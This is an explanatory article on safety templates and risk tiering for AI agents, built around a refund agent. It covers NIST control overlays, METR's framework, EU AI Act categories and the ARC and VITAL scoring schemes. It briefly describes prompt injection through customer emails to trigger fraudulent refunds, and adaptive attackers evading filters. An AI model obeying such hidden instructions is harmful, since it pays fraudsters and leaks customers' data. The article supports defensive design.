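# Safety templates for AI systems: standard guards, checks and permitted architectures by risk tier

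## What a safety template contains

A safety template is a reusable specification for one kind of AI system with a stated use and level of risk. It lists the designs a builder may choose from, the safeguards that must run alongside the model, the tests the system must pass, and the records its owner must keep. No complete template of this kind is in general use for AI yet. Partial ones exist in security standards, the engineering of safety-critical machinery, AI law, and research on how to argue that a system is safe, but many are drafts or proposals.

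Suppose a retailer connects a language model to its mailbox, order database and payment system. The result is an agent, a system that can act as well as write. It reads 10,000 customer emails a day, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to €200. The cap limits the loss from any single mistake, but losses could still add up. If one email in a hundred drew an undeserved €200 refund, the retailer would lose €20,000 a day. Anyone who knows the address can write to the agent, and a fraudster can hide instructions to the model in an email, an attack called prompt injection. The agent could also send customers' names, addresses and purchase histories from the order database to the wrong person.

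The retailer's developers probably know retail software well but have never built a defence against prompt injection. They have to decide whether the model may trigger a payment itself, which filters to put in front of it, how many fraudulent emails to test it on, how many wrong payouts are too many, and what to log in case someone asks later. Every other retailer building the same system faces the same decisions. With a ready-made specification, the developers could take most of the answers from specialists and spend their own time on what is specific to their shop.

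### The parts in order

| Part | What it contains | A possible entry for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared purpose | A written statement of what the system is for, who uses it, what it may act on and what is excluded | Handles refund emails from customers; may read orders and refund up to €200; may not edit addresses or prices |
| Risk tier | A category of expected harm or capability, with requirements attached in advance | The tier for agents that move money and read personal data |
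| Permitted architecture | A way of connecting model, tools, data and permissions that the template allows at that tier | The model proposes a refund; ordinary code checks the order and the cap, then pays |
| Guards | Parts that block, limit or escalate inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs | A filter on incoming email; a rule that sends odd refunds to a person |
| Checks | Tests or reviews with a stated pass mark, before release or at set points afterwards | A trial on known frauds, with a maximum number of wrong payouts |
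| Evidence | The records that show all of this happened | Trial results, model version, a log of each refund and the email behind it |
| Expiry conditions | Changes after which the template no longer covers the system | A new model, a higher cap, a new tool |

Each part depends on the ones before it. If the retailer later lets the agent also cancel orders, the declared purpose changes, the tier may change, and the old trial no longer covers what the agent does. Without expiry conditions, the retailer could keep citing last year's results for an agent that now has a new model and two new tools.

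An email filter is a guard because it works on live traffic, while the trial in which developers run it on known frauds before release is a check. The trial usually produces two numbers: the *miss rate*, which is the share of harmful cases that the guard fails to stop, and the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless cases that it stops or flags. If 100 of a day's 10,000 emails are fraudulent, a filter that lets through 10 of them and holds 99 of the 9,900 honest ones has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Staff then have 189 held emails to read, more than half of them from honest customers. The miss rate holds only for the frauds in the trial. An *adaptive attacker*, who studies the filter and then changes method, may get through far more often.

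Besides logs and test results, the evidence may include a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In an *audit*, someone other than the builders uses the evidence to examine whether the system and its records meet stated requirements.

At least one regulator has arranged its guidance in a similar order. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners. The framework groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance (OCC, 2026). None of the headings covers which designs a bank may use. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework guides examiners' judgement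 and sets no enforceable standards for banks.

### Catalogue, baseline, overlay

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is working on something more detailed for AI security, based on its existing catalogue of controls. A *control* is a single technical or organisational safeguard. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, covers all kinds of information systems and threats including hostile attacks, human error and natural disasters. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for the sixth control in the access control family. A number in brackets, as in SA-11(02), marks an enhancement, which strengthens or extends the base control. Many controls also have blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, has one for how often to scan.

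Few organisations need the whole catalogue. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, defines three security *baselines*, which are minimum sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Impact means the damage that would follow if information leaked, if somebody altered it, or if the system stopped working. A system is low impact if that damage would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. An organisation rates its system, takes the matching baseline and then adjusts it to its own circumstances, a step NIST calls tailoring.

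An *overlay* is a set of controls tailored in advance for a whole class of systems. According to NIST, the writers of an overlay select controls from the catalogue, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance for the particular application, and can fill in values the catalogue leaves blank. They may start from a baseline or assemble a set independently. NIST lists earlier overlays for email systems, supply-chain risk and controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not secret. The AI overlays are optional, and organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

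The AI project opened in August 2025, when NIST (2025) published a concept paper and invited outsiders to comment. In January 2026 an annotated outline followed, in which NIST (2026) planned five volumes, in this order of release:

- NISTIR 8605, an overview and the methodology.
- NISTIR 8605A, on using and fine-tuning predictive AI.
- NISTIR 8605B, on adapting and using generative AI.
- NISTIR 8605C, on security controls for AI developers.
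- NISTIR 8605D, on agents, both single agents and multi-agent systems.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) explains the categories. Predictive AI forecasts outcomes from historical data, as in résumé review or credit underwriting, while generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. Agents make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision, and multi-agent systems coordinate several agents. The refund agent therefore falls under volume D, the last in the queue. Its builder would also want volume B, because a language model does the reading and writing. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way.

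NIST prepares each volume in three steps. First, it takes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and matches the attacks and their remedies to controls in SP 800-53. Next, it marks which of those controls an organisation should already have from the moderate baseline. Then it tailors the controls to concrete use cases. Volume A covers a company that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and automates the repair orders, and an employer that screens résumés.

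### The entry for least privilege

Least privilege (AC-06) is the rule that every person and program should have only the access its job requires. Its entry in the January outline has six fields.

Each entry starts with the control's code and name, which link it to the full text in the catalogue. The next field records whether the control belongs to the moderate baseline. AC-06 does, so an organisation at that level already applies least privilege in some form and uses the entry to adapt it. The entry then gives the phase of the AI life cycle, which can be model training, model deployment, model maintenance or "continuous". AC-06 is continuous. In the assumptions field, NIST notes that access control for the AI system may be part of the organisation's wider system for managing identities. In that case, the retailer would add its agent to the system that already handles staff logins.

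The main guidance is in the tailoring field, which has room for recommended values for the blanks, changes to the control's wording or explanatory discussion, related controls and further references. For AC-06, NIST fills in only the discussion, extending least privilege beyond people to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and to data access throughout the model's life. NIST suggests separate, unshared identities for training pipelines, the services that run the model and the agents that monitor it. It also says service accounts should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources, and it expects the necessary permissions to change over the life cycle.

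The last field holds two attack codes, NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, from the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy. A security engineer can use them to look up which threats the control is meant to counter.

An engineer at the retailer could turn this into four settings. The agent gets its own account, which no employee uses. The account can read only the orders of the customer who wrote the email. It can call the refund function but not the one that edits bank details. The monitoring software runs under a different account. The engineer would have to infer all four, because the entry contains the principle and the kinds of identity it applies to, but no test of whether the permissions are tight enough.

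The outline's other worked examples are much the same. Of the eleven in all, five belong to the moderate baseline and six go beyond it, including threat modelling during development and protection against the theft of model data. NIST adds discussion to every example but does not change the wording of any control. It fills in a blank only in RA-05, where it calls for scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and otherwise at intervals the organisation chooses. For SA-15(01), on quality metrics, NIST expects organisations to hold back a model that misses its metrics, but it gives no number and leaves the metrics to them.

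NIST describes the list as incomplete and names nearly fifty further candidates, such as input validation, output filtering and fail-safe procedures, so the eventual drafts may be firmer. The January outline would help a competent security team remember what to consider, but an assessment against it would be hard to fail.

### What the overlays leave out

The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. For the refund agent, this covers a fraudster who persuades the model to pay, a leak of order histories, and an attack that floods the mailbox until the service stops. It does not obviously cover an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a complaint and refusing a refund the customer should have had. The boundary is not entirely clear, because NIST's entry on impact analysis (CM-04) mentions that small configuration changes can introduce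 bias or make outputs less accurate. But NIST chooses controls by starting from a list of attacks, so the overlays will tend to omit harms that need no attacker. For example, a résumé-screening model like the one in volume A can be entirely secure and still reject good candidates for bad reasons.

NIST also assumes that an organisation using the overlays already has a risk-management process, a cybersecurity programme and the moderate baseline in place. Federal agencies and large firms may well have all three, but a mid-sized retailer may not, and the overlays would then cover only the top layer of what it needs. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it. Because of the assumption, the outline covers a single level of risk, with no guidance on what a builder should add for a high-impact system or could drop for a low-impact one.

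The overlay therefore lacks or only partly covers several parts of a full template. It has use cases in place of a declared purpose. Its candidate controls include partitioning and process isolation, but it has no list of permitted architectures. Its checks have no pass marks. Changes to a model can trigger a new scan under RA-05, but the overlay sets no condition under which it as a whole stops being valid.

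NIST is also behind its own timetable. It first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first two volumes to the quarter ending 30 June 2026 and scheduled final versions of the whole series for 2027, if resources allow. The project's home page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), has an update from 20 October 2026 but lists no draft volume after the January outline. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of the attack taxonomy, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them, so the codes in the AC-06 entry may need revision before anyone has used them in a finished overlay.

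The project's name includes "super intelligence" because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gives SI the meaning that US law already gives AI, and that it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. A federal document about super intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary customer-service bot, as the OCC's framework for banks does. NIST renamed its project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October but did not change its earlier publications. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still used "AI". Readers of the overlays may also confuse this SI with the SP 800-53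 prefix SI, which has long stood for "system and information integrity". SI-10, for example, is a control on input validation.

### A fill-in framework for a whole company

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what advanced AI models can do, has written a different kind of template, for companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain and is written in the voice of an imaginary developer, with bracketed gaps for a real one to fill in. Most of it follows the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The November 2025 version adds material from SB-53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. A key marks which passages come from the European rules, the Californian law or neither, so a company's lawyers can see which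 sentences they could cut and at what legal risk.

NIST assumes one level of risk, whereas METR sets requirements by tier. In METR's August 2025 version, a model reaches the tier for cyber offence when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, well enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them. Before releasing it to outsiders, the company must verify the identity of users who want the advanced hacking capabilities, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter inputs and outputs. METR also requires least privilege for AI agents inside the company once a model could sabotage the company's own safety work.

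The November version also has triggers for reassessment, which serve much the same purpose as expiry conditions. The company runs light evaluations each time effective compute (a measure of the computation behind a model) doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools. It repeats the full assessment before release, after material changes, and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

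METR leaves some hard parts of the document blank, with a placeholder where the developer should justify its choice of trigger points. The August version also leaves the tier for harmful manipulation (the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour) undefined, with a note that someone should define a measurable one. METR states in a disclaimer that it does not believe the document is state of the art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

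The retailer can do little with this framework directly. The company that trained the refund agent's underlying model might fill it in, but METR's tiers concern large cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, which are far more serious than a wrong refund. The retailer needs NIST's level of detail about accounts and permissions, plus tiers and reassessment triggers, which METR has and NIST so far lacks.

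Standardising such documents should above all save expertise. Few people understand attacks on language-model agents, but a small group of them could write one overlay for thousands of firms to apply. Insurers and regulators should also find it easier to compare systems, since two retailers could test against the same frauds with the same pass mark. Builders should be able to release sooner because they can skip the argument over what belongs on the list. But copying a template also copies its flaws. METR warns that the mitigations in its tiers may not be sufficient for them, and every company that adopts the tiers unchanged inherits any shortfall. Templates also go out of date, and agents are developing faster than NIST is publishing. A standard could also do harm by leading developers to think less about their particular system. If the retailer's agent can issue gift cards and the template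 doesn't mention them, the developers may never test that tool.

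## Declaring the purpose and assigning the risk tier

A retailer could describe its refund agent as "an AI assistant that improves customer service". Nothing in the logs could ever contradict that sentence, so nobody could use it to pick a tier, plan a trial or notice that the agent had drifted into other work. A declared purpose becomes useful when a single log entry could prove it false. For the refund agent it might look like this:

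| Field | Entry | A record that would prove it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Decides refund requests for goods from the retailer's own shops | A reply that settles a warranty claim |
| Users | Customers with an order; service staff who take escalated cases | A refund to someone with no matching order |
| Inputs | The incoming email and the sender's own orders | A query for another customer's order |
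| Permitted actions | Reply, escalate, or refund up to €200 per order to the original card | Two refunds on one order, or a payment to a new card |
| Setting | The Dutch and Belgian shops, with staff on duty | A refund at an hour when nobody was on duty |
| Exclusions | No changes to addresses or prices, no credit decisions, no rating of staff | A call to the function that edits addresses |

Exclusions are the hardest to police. A manager who exports the agent's conversations to compare the performance of service staff would break the last exclusion, and the agent's logs would not record the violation.

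Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) ask for a similar statement in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. Their statement also covers neighbouring systems, the decisions that the output influences, the points at which the agent must hand over to a person, and the assumptions about human oversight. If the retailer assumes that staff read every escalated email within a day, it should write that down so that the assumption can be checked against timestamps.

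They also separate nominal autonomy, the actions that the normal workflow permits, from effective autonomy. Effective autonomy covers whatever the agent could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed or an attacker got in. If the refund agent's account can technically edit bank details, an assessor should rate the agent as able to edit them, even if the exclusions rule this out.

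### The purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act ties legal duties to a system's purpose, so its definitions are a sensible starting point for a template. *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional who uses a system. A retailer that builds and uses its own agent is therefore both provider and deployer.

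Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. Customers will send warranty claims to the refund address, and some may use their own AI assistants to file refund claims in bulk. Both belong in the template next to the exclusions, because the builder should test for them even though the agent isn't meant to handle them.

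The purpose can also change after the sale. Suppose a small shop buys a ready-made refund agent and lets it decide which customers may pay in instalments. The Act lists judging creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so under *Article 25* the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties, even if it never changed the code. The vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. If the vendor clearly specified that buyers may not turn the product into a high-risk system, it has none of these obligations, and the shop must meet its duties without the vendor's help.

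Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, warns in CEE Legal Matters that companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. The article describes a hypothetical company whose staff start screening CVs with Microsoft's Copilot even though Microsoft's policy forbids it.

Article 25 applies to a change of purpose only when the change makes the system high-risk. The shop can therefore let the agent cancel orders without taking on new duties under that article. A template needs a stricter rule that requires the builder to start over for any action outside the declared purpose.

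A general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare. The Act defines it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that builders can integrate into many kinds of system. The same model could draft refund replies, screen résumés and summarise court files. Its developer can forbid certain uses but can't specify the users, inputs or setting, because customers choose those later. The declaration therefore has to describe the finished system, once somebody has added instructions, tools and permissions.

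Some vendors sell the finished system as general-purpose too. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service does not exclude that use if the sales page shows a recruiter using the product. The guidelines are a draft and not binding.

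*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, lists agents along with general-purpose systems as cases where the purpose and the risk class are harder to discern. The refund agent is an easy case because it has only a few tools, but an agent with a web browser and a company credit card would be much harder to describe in six fields.

### Tiers by use

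The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from systems such as chatbots, and leaves most others alone. General-purpose models have separate rules.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

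A provider can still declare that a listed system is not high-risk if the system meets one of four conditions. One condition, according to the law firm Freshfields, is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories. But AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes that a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now as follows:

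- 2 February 2025: the original bans took effect.
- 2 August 2026: the transparency duties took effect, a date that the law firm COBALT stresses did not move.
- 2 December 2026: new bans took effect on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Generative systems that were on the market before August also had until this date to start marking their output as machine-made.
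- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: they start for AI in regulated products.

A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply to its category is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that launches in November 2027 therefore has a reason to avoid significant design changes, which may not be good for safety.

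The refund agent is not high-risk under these rules. The closest high-risk area is essential services, which covers decisions on public benefits and healthcare, credit scoring (except to detect financial fraud) and some insurance pricing, but not shoe refunds. The civil-liberties group Statewatch reprints the wording in *Annex I*, an appendix on the Act's high-risk list. The retailer has to do little more than make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

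The amount of money doesn't affect the category. The retailer could raise the cap from €200 to €20,000 without changing it, but deciding on a €50 instalment plan would make the agent high-risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but legislators estimated these once, roughly, for each listed use, and nobody estimates them for the individual system. A builder can therefore classify a system quickly, without measurements, but a dangerous system can avoid the high-risk category if its use isn't listed.

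### Tiers by capability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, ignores use and counts abilities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a system gets one point for each of three properties:

- Strong autonomy means performing many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, as a financial trading bot does.
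- Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the model, and significant ability to learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts on the tasks the model does best. If the model is general, it must do so across a broad range.

DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold scores one, for intelligence. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scores two because it is also general. The score determines what a developer would owe national authorities:

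| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | A safety audit that includes simulated attacks |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
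| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same |

The institute proposes this as law, and no country has adopted it. The refund agent's tier depends on whether one assesses the finished product or the model inside it. The product pays out money with nobody watching each step, so its autonomy is probably strong. Its job is narrow, and whether handling refunds well is expert performance is debatable. That puts it in RT1 or RT2. But if the model is o3, it has two points before the retailer gives it any authority to act, and three once autonomy is added. The retailer would then need a mathematical proof of controllability before the agent could issue refunds. The institute's examples include both models and finished products, so they don't settle which one to assess.

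Developers of frontier models use capability differently, setting a threshold for each dangerous ability and attaching safeguards to it in advance, as METR does for hacking in its fill-in framework. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called its tiers AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called its thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at High needed safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needed them during development. The companies revise these documents, so a template that refers to one should cite the version.

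These thresholds are of little use to the retailer. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the refund agent paid the maximum on every one of its 10,000 daily emails, the retailer would lose €2 million a day. The retailer can learn from the model's tier which protections the developer has already added, but none of them was designed for refunds.

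### Tiers by expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes classifying frontier systems by expected harm rather than by capability. It came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The memo acknowledges that capability tests are simple to run, but argues that they establish only the minimum a model can do and can miss dangers in a model with uneven abilities. They also leave out how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed, who might misuse the model, and how well the targets can defend themselves.

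Their preferred tiers take the form "an X% chance of Y harm". For example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. They do not propose real cut-offs because they think the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept.

Nuclear and aviation engineers already work this way. It lets a builder calculate how much each safeguard is worth. As an invented example, suppose the refund agent makes 20 undeserved refunds a day, averaging €40, which costs about €292,000 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance of an attack that makes the agent pay out €200 for every email until staff stop it a day later. The attack would cost €2 million, or €40,000 a year in expectation. Ordinary mistakes are therefore expected to cost about seven times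 as much, although the attack would probably get more attention in planning. Limiting total payouts to €300,000 a day would cut the expected cost of the attack to €6,000 a year, so the limit is worth having if it costs less than €34,000 a year. The retailer couldn't make this comparison using an ARC or VITAL score, or a place on the AI Act's list. Common units would also let a government add up the risks from many companies, which Caputo and colleagues consider important because society bears all of them at once.

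The objection is that nobody can estimate some harms. Caputo and colleagues concede this for loss of control over AI, because the possible outcomes vary too widely, and for damage to fundamental rights or the information environment, which they think may be inherently qualitative. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If an email discloses a customer's address to the wrong person, the result is usually an annoyance, but occasionally a violent ex-partner could learn where the customer lives. The retailer has no data on how often that happens and no defensible way to put a monetary value on the harm.

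For such cases, Caputo and colleagues propose writing out representative scenarios. A scenario that happens in full marks the top tier, and partial versions mark lower ones. If scenarios can't be written either, they would base the tiers on capability. They also propose a safety buffer below each cut-off, so that a borderline system lands in the stricter tier. The buffer would be wider where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers.

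Numerical risk estimates seem much better suited to frequent, countable losses than to the catastrophes that frontier developers worry about most. A buffer only works if somebody can estimate the measurement error, and nobody can do that for loss of control. A made-up probability could be worse than none, because it might put a dangerous system in a low tier and make that decision look rigorous. For the refund agent, it is reasonable to quantify the financial losses and treat the address leak as a scenario.

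### Tiers by score

A scoring scheme combines several ratings into one tier without claiming to measure harm. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

- Autonomy, the scope of its decisions, and how far its actions feed into one another.
- Its authority to act, the number of systems it reaches, and its control over other agents.
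- The number of people a failure would affect, and whether anyone can undo its actions.
- Its memory, the sensitivity of its data, the harm that could accumulate as it combines data, and the routes by which data could leave.

A separate autonomy rating, from L1 to L5, records how far the agent works without its user. An agent is in Tier 1 if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and an autonomy rating of L3 or L4 can move a borderline case up from Tier 1. A score of 3 on any dimension, or an autonomy rating of L5, puts it in Tier 3.

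The average score can never change the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low risk from medium. Any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already settles the tier. Apart from the autonomy level, ARC assigns the tier by the worst dimension alone, which is a defensible rule. In their example of a decision-support system, the average is 1.42, which looks low, but the system goes to Tier 3 because it reads regulated data.

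They anticipate the complaint that this is too restrictive, and reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. A more practical worry is that the tiers barely distinguish one agent from another. Of their seven sample agents, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that autocompletes code for a programmer, who accepts or rejects each suggestion, counts as medium risk.

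The refund agent could fall in Tier 2 or Tier 3. The sample transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 1 for authority to act and is placed in Tier 2. But the rubric reserves a 1 for read-only or advisory agents and assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. By that wording, the refund agent belongs in Tier 3 because it pays customers itself. It may also score 3 for being public-facing. Liu and colleagues also list customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently under a different type, autonomous agents, which they place in Tier 3. A Tier 2 agent needs controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, while a Tier 3 agent needs controls such as third-party validation and possibly board approval.

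VITAL, from Burugupalli and colleagues at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, has a formula:

risk score = base risk × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Base risk is scored from 1 to 10. An agent scores 1 to 3 if it retrieves, summarises or points out patterns, 4 if it applies fixed rules, and 5 or 6 if it makes recommendations for a person to decide on. It scores 7 if it carries out pre-approved actions within set bounds, 8 if it plans its own route to a goal, 9 if it trades off several goals, and 10 if it changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency are each 1, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher values for actions that are harder to undo and reasoning that is harder to inspect. The multiplier for patient impact is 1 for no impact, 1.25 for indirect impact, 1.5 if the agent affects who may join a trial, and 3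 for direct care or safety-critical actions.

A score below 5 is Low, 5 to below 10 is Moderate, 10 to below 20 is High, 20 to below 35 is Very High, and above 35 is Critical. Burugupalli and colleagues then set a minimum tier. If patient impact is 1.5, the tier is at least High. If it is 3, the tier is at least Very High, or Critical if the agent is also on rung 7 or above.

The floor matters because multiplication can hide a severe harm almost as well as averaging can. For example, an agent that only looks up drug doses for nurses has a base risk of 1 and a patient impact of 3, and its answers are easy to trace and correct. Its score is 3, which is Low, although a wrong dose could kill someone. The floor raises the tier to Very High.

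For a business without patients, Burugupalli and colleagues suggest replacing patient impact with the consequences that matter in its field, and recalibrating the cut-offs. The refund agent is on rung 7. The retailer can ask for a wrong refund back but won't always get it, so reversibility is 1.25. With full logs, transparency is 1. Under the original cut-offs, the agent is High if the consequences rate 1.25, with a score of 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.9, and Moderate if they rate 1, with a score of 8.75. A retail version would also need its own floor, perhaps rating any agent with access to home addresses at least High.

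The tier sets how much testing, monitoring and documentation the agent needs. Before anyone tests its behaviour, Burugupalli and colleagues want eight control requirements in place:

- Quality and governance system: who approves and oversees the agent, and who takes escalated cases.
- Data governance and integrity: where its data comes from, how good it is and who may see it.
- Agent design controls: limits that hold whatever the model does, such as least privilege, blocked actions and stopping rules.
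- Verification and validation approach: the test methods and the criteria for acceptance.
- Traceability of system behaviour: logs from which someone could reconstruct what the agent did.
- Operational monitoring and change control: ways to spot declining performance, and triggers for fresh validation.
- Third-party and supplier management: a record of outside models, tools and data, with a plan for when one fails.
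- Transparency and auditability: enough information for an independent reviewer to see what the agent did, why, and on what evidence.

Most of these would be familiar to anyone who has validated ordinary software in a regulated industry. Burugupalli and colleagues compared existing rules and standards and found that coverage was weakest for agent design controls and traceability.

### One agent, several tiers

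| Scheme | Result for the refund agent | What it turns on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk; customers must know they are dealing with AI | Whether the use is on the list |
| Future of Life Institute | RT1, RT2 or RT3 | Whether one counts the job or the model inside |
| Expected harm | About €332,000 a year on invented figures, plus a scenario for leaked addresses | Error rates, attack odds and amounts |
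| ARC | Tier 2 or Tier 3 | Whether one follows the sample profile or the rubric |
| VITAL | Moderate or High | How serious a wrong refund is |

The schemes disagree partly about whose losses count. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a refund paid to a fraudster harms none of these. ARC, and VITAL once a company adapts it, also count damage to the organisation that runs the agent. The Future of Life Institute is concerned with systems that could escape human control, so it considers the model's power rather than the refunds. A "high risk" rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scheme it comes from.

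The schemes also treat human review differently. If a clerk must approve every refund, the risk classification stays the same under the Commission's draft guidelines because, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out, human review does not change the system's purpose. Under the institute's count, the agent would probably lose its point for autonomy. In VITAL, it could drop from rung 7 to rung 5, for a score of 7.8, but only if the software makes payment impossible without the clerk. If the agent's account could still reach the payment function, its effective autonomy would not change. VITAL's approach seems the most useful for a template because it gives the builder a reason to enforce the approval in code.

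A template author in Europe has to determine the legal category anyway. Because that category imposes almost no requirements on the refund agent, the engineering requirements have to come from another scheme, and VITAL's is currently the most detailed. Its numbers deserve little trust, though. Burugupalli and colleagues describe them as illustrative, not empirically derived, and concede that the factors may interact in ways that simply multiplying them misses. For instance, poor transparency may matter more when an action is hard to undo.

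### Cut-offs and under-declaration

With tiers, a small difference in judgement can lead to a large difference in duties. Burugupalli and colleagues tested how far their tiers depend on the chosen multipliers by rescoring four drug-development agents with a narrower spread of values. Three of the four dropped a tier, including one that had originally scored exactly 10.0, on the edge of High. With the same narrower values, the refund agent would score about 8.5 and drop to Moderate, even though the agent itself would be unchanged.

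Builders know where the cut-offs are and can save money by landing in a lower tier. A developer can stop training just short of 10²⁷ operations, and a retailer can convince itself that its system merits only a 1 for consequences. Every scheme here depends to some extent on builders describing their own systems honestly. Under the AI Act, providers classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC. Nobody has yet shown that two assessors who apply VITAL to the same agent would reach the same tier. Burugupalli and colleagues plan to measure this on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months.

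The retailer could also under-declare by describing its system as two components, one that only reads emails and one that only pays approved refunds, and claiming a low tier for each. The Commission's draft guidelines largely block this. According to Freshfields, agents that coordinate their actions count as one system, and only separable parts with purely procedural or preparatory functions may stay outside. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member.

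If the declaration is specific enough, an assessor can also check it without relying on the builder's opinion of the risk. The assessor can compare the declared actions with a month of recorded tool calls, and the declared autonomy with the permissions on the agent's account.

An honest declaration can still go out of date. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Burugupalli and colleagues give a longer list of material changes for their example agents, covering models, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and the way components work together. The refund agent's developers should also recheck its tier when any of the template's expiry conditions is met.

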